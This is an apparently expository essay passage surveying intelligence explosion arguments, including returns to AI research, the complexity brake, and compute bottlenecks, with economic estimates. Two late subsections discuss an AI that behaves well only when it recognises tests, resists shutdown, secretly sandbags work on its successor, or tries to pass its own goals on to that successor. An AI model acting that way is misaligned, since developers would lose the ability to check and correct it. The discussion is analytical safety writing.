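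Bostrom used falling recalcitrance for the 18-month curve described earlier. He supposed that before AI contributes much to its own design, a roughly constant human effort doubles its capacity every 18 months. He thought this roughly matched the combined effect of better software and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If constant effort keeps producing doublings, the effort needed for each unit of improvement must fall in inverse proportion to capacity. The curve follows if the AI then adds its own effort, at first equal to that of the humans, so that dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where intelligence I starts at 1. Under this equation, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, the time it would take to double without the AI's help.

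The philosopher David Chalmers based his argument for an intelligence explosion on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If an AI can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, each successor can do the same, and the percentage gain never shrinks. After a hundred generations, intelligence would have increased nearly 14,000-fold. Chalmers thought the returns might be even better than proportionate, because a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer as opposed to nothing of importance.

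### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad replies that the Turing example shows what happened at one moment, when computing had just begun and nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were excellent then, but they deny that returns will stay that good through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It is also odd to call Turing's advantage small if his achievement is the measure of his design ability.

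Thorstad thinks claims of long periods of accelerating growth are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

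He expects AI to slow down in a similar way mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The fish near the surface are caught quickly, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

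Replacing human researchers with AI would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries. Thorstad grants that AI systems would cope better with one cause of the slowdown, the growing mass of knowledge that researchers must master before they can add to it. But he says the shortage of easy discoveries comes from the problem itself, so it affects anyone who works on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large after many cycles of self-improvement. He adds that limited physical resources and slow processes outside the software could delay progress even if good ideas were still plentiful.

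Thorstad also argues that Bostrom misreads Moore's law. The chip industry did not keep its research effort constant, so its steady doublings do not show that improvement was getting easier in the way Bostrom supposed. Doubling hardware capacity is also not the same as doubling intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's own formula, with this correction, would not even give exponential growth.

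### What the chip record shows

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity in several industries as the growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers. The density of transistors on chips grew by about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century, but the number of researchers behind each doubling rose more than eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor. It also fell in crop breeding and medicine, and for the United States economy as a whole it has dropped by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

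Thorstad is right that the effort behind chip research was not constant. But the same figures don't show that recalcitrance rose, because Bloom and colleagues measure the effort behind each doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort behind each additional unit. From 1971 to 2014 there was time for between 21 and 22 doublings, which multiply density about three million times. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971. It took about eighteen times as many researchers, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold.

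If intelligence were measured in transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as quickly as Bostrom assumed, and his equation would still give an intelligence explosion after correcting for rising effort. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence improves more slowly than hardware.

Thorstad has better evidence for diminishing returns. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

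But whether an improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Chess players are ranked by Elo rating, where each equal gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. A program that gains 100 points with every doubling of computing power therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. The results are good evidence against treating computing power as a measure of intelligence, as Bostrom came close to doing. But neither rating nor odds measures how good a researcher the program would be, so the results don't show how much an AI's ability to improve AI rises when its computing power doubles.

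Whether research productivity is falling is disputed. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that research effort in agriculture and most other sectors has grown much faster than productivity, but deny that this shows researchers becoming less productive. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the figures for the whole United States economy. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from that of harder problems. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out statistically that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes researchers drove the growth needs other reasons to think so, not that research is useless.

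### Faster progress on harder problems

Yudkowsky had already tried to state the problem more exactly in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). He thought the central issue was the return on reinvested cognition, meaning how much additional mental work results from using some of it to improve the computers and algorithms that produce it. He drew on evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. Brains use a lot of energy, yet our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, which suggested to him that the benefits of additional cognition had continued to outweigh the energy it required. He proposed that both sides write down their assumptions as curves of returns, so that people could check which curves were inconsistent with the historical evidence.

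The evolutionary evidence seems weak here. It suggests that cleverer foragers had more surviving children, but no forager was redesigning brains, and the return to doing that could be much better or much worse. Yudkowsky's framing of the question has lasted better. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses the return as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles in capacity when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. When capacity doubles, the same chips can do twice as much mental work, for instance by running twice as many AI researchers.

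In a hypothetical company, AI systems do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes f times as much research as the last. If f is 1.5, the doubled workforce has 1.5 times as much work and finishes in 9 months. If f is 2.5, it takes 15 months. Each doubling takes f/2 times as long as the one before, and r equals 1/log₂f.

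| | f = 1.5 (r ≈ 1.7) | f = 2 (r = 1) | f = 2.5 (r ≈ 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6.75 months | 12 months | 18.75 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 12 months | 23.4 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 3 years 9 months | 10 years | 33 years |

This calculation treats research effort as constant within each doubling and lets it jump at the end. In practice the workforce would grow as the software improved, which would shorten all these times but leave the dividing line at f = 2.

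Research gets harder in all three columns, but in the first it also gets faster. With f = 1.5, the tenth doubling takes 38 times as much research as the first, but 512 times as many researchers do it, so it takes less than a month. Thorstad is right that small increases in difficulty compound over many cycles, but his argument leaves out that the workforce compounds too. He could fairly reply that f might not stay at 1.5 while software improves a thousandfold.

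The chip record also gives a value for f. If the research behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold over 21 or 22 doublings, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last, and r was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though they suspect that both are somewhat too high. Erdil and colleagues discuss estimates of about 0.25 to 0.32 for the productivity of the whole United States economy, which means that each doubling takes roughly nine to sixteen times as much research as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress in chips would still have accelerated if chips had been able to design chips, with twice the density giving twice the research effort. Growth in the economy's productivity would have slowed very quickly if the research workforce had only doubled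 each time productivity did.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues, who were then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for several kinds of software. They used a standard equation from growth economics:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side of the equation is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. I is research input and θ is a constant. A larger β means that progress gets harder more quickly as software improves. A smaller λ means that adding researchers at any one time helps less, because they duplicate work or get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". If research input grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, which means that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

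| Software | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (optimizing under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (testing whether logical formulas can be true) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the evidence for it is especially thin. Erdil and colleagues took their figure for progress from another paper's summary, which says that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. Since hardware doubles every two years under Moore's law, they assumed that the algorithms had doubled in efficiency at the same rate.

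Chess has by far the best data, with more than 250 measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily count of the tests that volunteers' computers ran on proposed improvements. Its central estimate, 0.83, is the only one below 1, but the data don't rule out a value above 1. If Erdil and colleagues had simply divided the growth of efficiency (55 percent a year) by the growth of testing (23 percent), they would have got 2.4. For each of the other four fields, they had only an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing on the subject. They started with a range of possible values from about 0.03 to 37 and used this single observation to narrow it. They warn that the results depend heavily on who is counted as a researcher, and that growing computing power for experiments may have contributed to software progress, in which case the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution.

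Eth and Davidson base their estimate largely on these numbers, so it is not an independent check. They give most weight to computer vision and mention an unpublished analysis by Epoch which suggests that r for language models is at least as high. They also make a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise taking this result with "an especially large grain of salt".

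Eth and Davidson then revise r upwards for two reasons. The first is that better training methods combine with other improvements, such as programs that give a model tools or break its work into steps. The second is that software research produces new abilities as well as ways to achieve old ones with less computing power. They think either could plausibly double r, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This estimate is for a period in which researchers had more computing power every year. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because it could no longer keep running more and larger experiments.

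That last range is the one to compare with the worked example, and 1 falls well inside it. The adjustments that produced it are matters of judgement and are as large as the distance from the threshold. On this evidence, software research could speed up or slow down once AI systems do all of it. Eth and Davidson think acceleration is at least decently likely, but say nobody can be confident either way.

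The value of r also doesn't determine how fast progress is at the start. Eth and Davidson imagine that full automation first cuts the doubling time for software to one month, because millions of AI researchers replace far fewer human ones. If r is 0.7, progress slows from then on, and the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirty-fold in under a year, which they compare very roughly with the recent yearly improvement of leading AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Even if returns do diminish, there might be a year of very rapid change before this slows progress much.

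### Copies and colleagues

The worked example assumes that more efficient software lets the company run more AI researchers, not that the researchers become more intelligent. This avoids Thorstad's objection that intelligence lags behind computing power, but the example also assumes that twice as many copies of an AI can do twice as much research.

Critics doubt that copies add up this way. People bring different training and ideas to a laboratory, and much scientific progress has come from collaboration and fierce disagreement. Copies of one AI start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Asking a chatbot for research ideas five times, for example, does not make the best idea five times as good. A company that duplicated one talented engineer a few times might get a nearly proportional increase in output, but if it replaced its whole staff with her duplicates, probably nobody would notice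 the mistakes she tends to miss.

Defenders reply that much research consists of separate tasks, which copies can work on at the same time. They add that excellent engineers are scarce, so a company that keeps hiring usually has to accept weaker recruits, whereas every copy is as good as the first. People also retrain and come up with new ideas throughout their careers. If an AI is as flexible as a human researcher, its copies could specialize in different subjects and become less alike.

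This disagreement matters more when r is close to 1. With r at 1.4, about the estimate for computer vision, each doubling of software takes 1.64 times as much research as the last. Progress then accelerates if doubling the number of copies multiplies useful research by more than 1.64, which is somewhat less than double. With r at 1.08, the estimate for linear programming, the threshold is 1.90, so doubling the copies must nearly double useful research.

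Crowding also affects human researchers, and r already includes some of this effect through λ. In the chess data, doubling the number of tests raised the rate of improvement by only about 31 percent. But historical data cannot show how crowding among AI copies differs from crowding among people. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore gives diminishing returns to parallel labour a separate parameter.

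Both sides have a point, and how much extra copies help probably depends on the work. Writing and checking code for a long list of experiments is easy to divide among copies. Choosing a new direction after the old one has stopped producing results is harder to divide, and a blind spot shared by the copies would do more damage there. A company could also use part of its gains to train a better AI instead of running more copies of the old one. It would then need to know how much better the new AI was at research, which again raises Thorstad's question about computing power and intelligence.

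### How far software can improve

r cannot stay above 1 forever. For any fixed stock of chips there must be some best possible software, and once researchers reach it, further effort achieves nothing and r is zero. Before then, r must fall below 1, and from that point progress slows.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how such a period of acceleration would end. He divides the strength of the feedback, meaning how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, by the rate at which further progress gets harder. While this ratio is above 1, each gain produces a larger one in the next round of development, and once it falls below 1 the gains shrink. In his model, the ratio must eventually fall below 1 because progress gets harder at a rate that rises without limit as AI approaches the ceiling. He sets this rate at 2/(1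 − x), where capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the ceiling. If the strength of the feedback stayed at 8, a number chosen here only for illustration, the ratio would be 4(1 − x). It would start at 4 and reach 1 when x is 0.75, so self-amplification would stop a quarter of the distance short of the ceiling.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more chips speed up progress without changing the ratio. Sharing improvements can change the ratio, and if laboratories learn enough from one another, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even though no laboratory would do so alone. The open, competitive growth that Hanson expected could therefore accelerate in the same way as Yudkowsky's single project.

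How much AI progress can accelerate depends on how far the first AI systems that can take over the research are from the limit of possible improvement. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. Humans were the first creatures able to do science, and it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the best possible. Eth and Davidson also expect the first such AI systems to need far more computation to train than a human brain performs as a person grows up. If so, the human brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible.

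These are reasons to think that software could improve a good deal, but they don't show how much. In a 2023 model, Davidson put the chance of accelerating software progress on fixed hardware at about 65 percent, and guessed that it would improve software by two to three orders of magnitude. In a later paper, Davidson and Houlden instead used years of AI progress at the recent pace, from chips and software combined. They put the chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of such progress into less than one at about 60 percent, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten at about 20 percent.

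Three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings. In the worked example with f = 1.5, ten doublings take 3 years and 9 months. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, all ten would take less than four months. The company would end up with about a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips. That might be enough to produce a superintelligence, or the company might only have more researchers about as clever as the ones it started with.

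## Complexity as a limit on self-improvement

Making AI researchers cleverer, and not just more numerous, may require understanding what makes a mind clever. The complexity brake is the claim that this understanding gets harder the further people pursue it. Diminishing returns would also slow progress, but they can have any cause, whereas the brake applies only where progress depends on understanding. If engineers can improve an AI by trying thousands of variations and keeping whatever works, they can make a lot of progress with a poor theory of why it works, or none.

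### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves introduced the term "complexity brake" in the October 2011 MIT Technology Review article "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were arguing against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth in the power of information technology to bring the singularity by about 2045. Allen and Greaves answered that faster chips would only run the same software faster. They argued that smarter software would require a "prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011), which scientists had barely begun to acquire.

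Allen and Greaves did not expect the singularity to come quickly. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling reproduced in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that people who study a natural system more deeply usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer's memory has billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined each circuit of the brain separately, so neuroscientists see more variation the closer they look. The brain is finite, though, and in the extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) they say that the growth in complexity will end one day. Their argument was about how soon the singularity could come, not whether it was possible.

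Kling thought that complexity had also slowed cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody had known about. Both can be true, but engineers could use Newton's laws long before physicists had answered the questions those laws left open.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the argument by three ways people might get the software: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that copying would fail without knowledge of how the brain's parts behave, and that complexity would also slow anyone who started from scratch. AI Impacts objects that such qualitative claims are hard to evaluate, because even slow progress can reach its goal by a given date.

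Kurzweil replied the same month in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). On complexity, he mainly argued that the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If the design took up 50 million bytes, each byte would have to account for two million connections, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. Kurzweil granted that learning adds a great deal of information, but said that an AI can learn too.

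This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit has its own design, but it does not show that the design is easy to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people spent centuries working out how to play it well. Kurzweil himself thought researchers would need to learn in detail how neurons work and how larger parts of the brain connect. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, a point that has turned out to matter more than the size of the genome.

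### Capability without understanding

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) rejected the premise that people must understand the brain to reproduce its intelligence. He expected scanners to become detailed enough for people to copy a brain into a computer, where it would think even if nobody understood how it worked. Nobody has copied a human brain this way, but developers have used a different method to build very capable systems that they do not understand.

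A language model consists largely of billions of numbers. They start out random, and training adjusts them many times, slightly improving the model's predictions of text each time. Developers choose the network's structure, the data and the training objective, but they don't write the rules the finished model uses to translate a sentence or repair a program, and for the most part they can't say what those rules are. Researchers have explained some of how models work internally, but nowhere near enough to work out from the numbers what a model will be able to do.

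Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity", as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of notes on such arguments. Their claim is untested, since no software has yet sparked a singularity. But developers have built AI systems that write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems without first having a theory of cognition. The general claim that developers must understand thinking before they can build a system that does a lot of it is therefore wrong.

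Allen and Greaves's claims about understanding itself have held up much better, since models have become more capable far faster than anyone has learned to explain them. The brake may also still apply to improvements that need a new idea. If a network gets better with more data and computing power, developers know how to improve it further, but they don't learn from this what to do if adding more stops working.

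Deep learning also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI, which was supposed to understand its own code and rewrite it. A trained network's code is comparatively short, and most of its ability is in its learned weights, which the AI would understand about as poorly as its makers do. Such an AI would more plausibly improve AI the way people do, by running experiments and training successors.

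### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on language models, revived the brake in 2026 with a version that does not depend on a theory of cognition. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that building a leading model is extremely complicated and getting more so. AI systems already help with the work, and he expects them to help much more. But he doubts that they can keep improving themselves without outside help, that each model will bring a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process will run without friction. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

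One obstacle to self-improvement is that AI can automate only narrow research. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has released a tool that lets AI agents run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error on test data. The agents can do this well, but people don't always find a model with lower error more useful. Lambert says the best researchers get many ideas to work together, while agents do well at improving one measure at a time. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful product, he says over 90 percent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement about automatic model design during his doctorate, but the technique never changed his job.

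The best reply is that balancing many aims is also a skill, which developers could train an AI to have. Yudkowsky had answered a related objection from the AI engineer François Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that natural selection did not shape people to build AI, so an AI specialized in that work might do it much better. This seems right, but training needs some way to score the results. Code can be scored in seconds, whereas it may take months to learn whether a decision about a model's whole direction was wise. The friction Lambert describes is therefore likely to last longest for the most important decisions.

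Lambert's biggest friction is that a company cannot usefully point 10,000 agents at one problem. He illustrates it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided among n workers. If p is 90 percent, 4 agents make the whole job about 3 times as fast, 40 make it about 8 times as fast, and 400 make it 9.8 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it 10 times as fast. Lambert sees something similar among his colleagues. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, fewer can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem.

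But Amdahl's law limits what a company gains from more workers, not from better ones. If an AI worked five times as fast as a person on the tenth of the job that can't be divided, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to fiftyfold. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. It supports Lambert's view that combining many minds works badly, but it also suggests that one better mind can avoid that problem. A tenfold speed-up would already be enormous, because it would fit ten years of progress into one even if the pace then stayed constant. Lambert's point that researchers need time to run experiments is stronger, because a cleverer manager does not make a training run finish sooner.

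The last friction is politics inside the companies. People decide who gets the chips, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth entirely on their own. He does not consider this a large obstacle, and executives can remove it whenever they like. Managers would be under pressure to give way if an AI chose experiments better than they did and a rival had already put its own AI in charge.

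Even if Lambert is right about all three, the changes he expects are large. He thinks AI could soon be able to replace most people who work remotely, and he predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But he doubts that this would lead to AI systems discovering a new approach as important as the ones that made them possible.

### Chollet's civilization

Chollet's objection was broader than Lambert's. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language or ordinary human abilities, and that people with extraordinary IQs rarely have extraordinary power. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he also noted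 that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

Chollet argued that civilization may eventually build such an intelligence, but through books, computers and the work of countless people. The new AI would be one more contributor and, like a person, it could not design its superior alone. If one part of the system improved rapidly, other parts would hold it back. Civilization has long been improving itself in this way, he wrote, and its scientific progress has been roughly linear.

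Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but asked why it should need so much that progress would be slow. An AI might take three days, rather than three decades, to learn to control an unfamiliar body. He also thought that differences between people are weak evidence about what is possible, since all human brains share nearly the same design. For example, the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets does not mean that humans can't.

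Chollet's count of brains is also weak evidence because almost none of those billions of people were trying to design a mind, and each had one brain and one lifetime. An AI could run as thousands of copies for as long as somebody paid for the computing power, and could start with much of what people have written down.

Chollet's argument about growth is stronger, though he overstated it. He claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky replied that world output has done so for a long time. But a whole civilization produces that output, and Chollet thought civilization was what mattered. Growth of a few percent a year is also not an explosion. Yudkowsky accepted that recent science has advanced roughly linearly, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single AI to have their problems. That expectation is a guess, since nobody has seen an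 AI run a research programme on that scale.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, but he thought science does accelerate, because people use its results to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

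If Barak is right, Chollet's argument counts against a single AI outpacing the rest of the world by itself, but not against acceleration, because civilization could still improve AI faster with AI's help. To rule that out, Chollet had to claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky called this claim startling, and it is hard to believe. He imagined AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, but would hardly stay the same.

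### Too complex to improve, too complex to check

If advanced AI systems become so complicated that even very capable AIs cannot improve them on purpose, people would probably find it hard to check them too. This is an inference from the arguments of Allen and Greaves, Lambert, and Barak, who do not draw it themselves. Barak comes closest when he writes that engineers can already create technologies they understand too poorly to model as anything but adversaries.

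Complexity could even hinder oversight more than capability, because trial and error is less useful for checking an AI than for improving it. Developers who want an AI to program better can score its programs and keep the changes that raise the score. But if they want to know whether it would resist shutdown given a real chance, they can score only its behaviour in tests, and good behaviour proves little if the AI recognizes the tests. Looking inside the system would help, but that takes the kind of understanding that complexity makes hard to get. A slow takeoff would therefore give people more years to study their AIs, but they might learn less each year.

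Checking does not always require full understanding. A mathematician can verify a proof that she could never have found, and a company can limit what an AI has access to without knowing how it thinks. Barak favours research on verifying that computer systems stay within set limits. Such methods would benefit from a slow takeoff, but a sceptic who expects complexity to slow AI down cannot assume that the extra time will make AI easier to control.

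### The AI's own alignment problem

The difficulty of understanding minds also strengthens Salib's objection that an AI might avoid building a more capable successor because it could not control the successor's goals. Like human developers, the AI cannot write its own goal into a network's weights, and a successor with different goals would be a stronger rival. The harder minds are to understand, the longer the AI may have to wait before it can build a successor safely.

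Despite this reluctance, the AI could still improve without changing its goals by running more copies of itself, moving to faster chips or writing better tools. It might also decide to risk changing its goals, for instance if it expected its developers to replace it soon with a system that shared none of them.

More importantly, the AI may not get to choose whether to build a successor. Its developers want a better model and can build one with the help of other AIs, or by ordering this one to do the work. If it refused openly, they would learn something about its goals and could retrain it. Secretly doing the work badly, or trying to give the successor its own goals, would already be a failure of control, whatever the speed of takeoff. The AI's reluctance would slow progress most if it could make the decision itself, and by then its developers would have lost much of their control over it.

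## Limits outside the software: computing power, experiments, data and people

An AI might be willing to build its successor and able to design it, but still have to wait for chips, test results or a person's approval. These waits hardly matter while the AI thinks slowly, but as its thinking speeds up, they come to determine how long development takes.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 of them for thinking and programming and 10 for experiments to run. Even if AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project would still take 10 days, so research would go only ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with experiments in place of the work that Lambert's agents could not divide. But researchers can also shorten the wait. If they decided that half the experiments were not worth running, the project would take 5 days, and research would go twenty times faster.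 Sceptics therefore have to show that an input is a true bottleneck, one that nobody can speed up or replace.

### Weak links and substitutes

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones apply a version of this argument to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap and people don't buy proportionally more of them. A growing share of spending goes to whatever has not become cheap, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If research works the same way, AI could automate a large part of it without making growth explosive.

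Charles Jones, one of the three, calls the slow tasks weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a product requires many tasks and all but one have infinite output. Total output is still only as large as the output of the remaining task.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. In AI research the two main inputs are thinking and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, extra thinking helps only up to a ceiling. The usual formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is:

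Research speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is compute, L is thinking and σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L. Suppose compute stays at 1 while AI multiplies the amount of thinking by a thousand. Research goes 266 times faster with an elasticity of 2, and 32 times faster with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, it goes not quite twice as fast, and even a million times as much thinking would not double the speed.

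### Compute for experiments

AI researchers find out what works mainly by training models and looking at the results, which takes a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 percent into final training runs.

Researchers at Epoch AI have used evidence from other industries to argue that thinking cannot easily replace this compute. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that a similar figure for AI research would limit software progress to about six times its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers. The economic estimates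 it reports put the limit between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute prices and research compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and labour are good substitutes.

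Their first model compares employees with the quantity of compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so it compares employees with the number of such experiments a company can afford, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

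In a simplified example, the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company ends up using a hundred times as much of it. Compute per employee has risen a hundredfold after a tenfold change in relative price, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the largest models have also grown a hundredfold, so a near-frontier experiment now takes a hundred times as much compute and costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of experiments per employee despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

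The first model allows an intelligence explosion if r is high enough. With compute fixed, the second allows one only if improvements become easier to find as the software gets better. In that case, human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is better. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The 90 percent estimate implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, rather than a third as much, though the two sources may define the categories differently.

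The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is also compatible with a value below 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case in between, with an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies goes on compute. If so, extra thinking with fixed compute has only a third of the effect of increasing both inputs. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3, and all their estimates for AI software are below that. Of the fields whose r values appeared earlier, only SAT solvers had a central estimate above 3.

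They think that more statistical work on old data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much the smaller budgets reduce what they discover. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. But few organizations can afford the largest runs. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would find much that existing machine-learning research hadn't, and would rather study which research tasks AI still can't do. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

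### Smaller and better experiments

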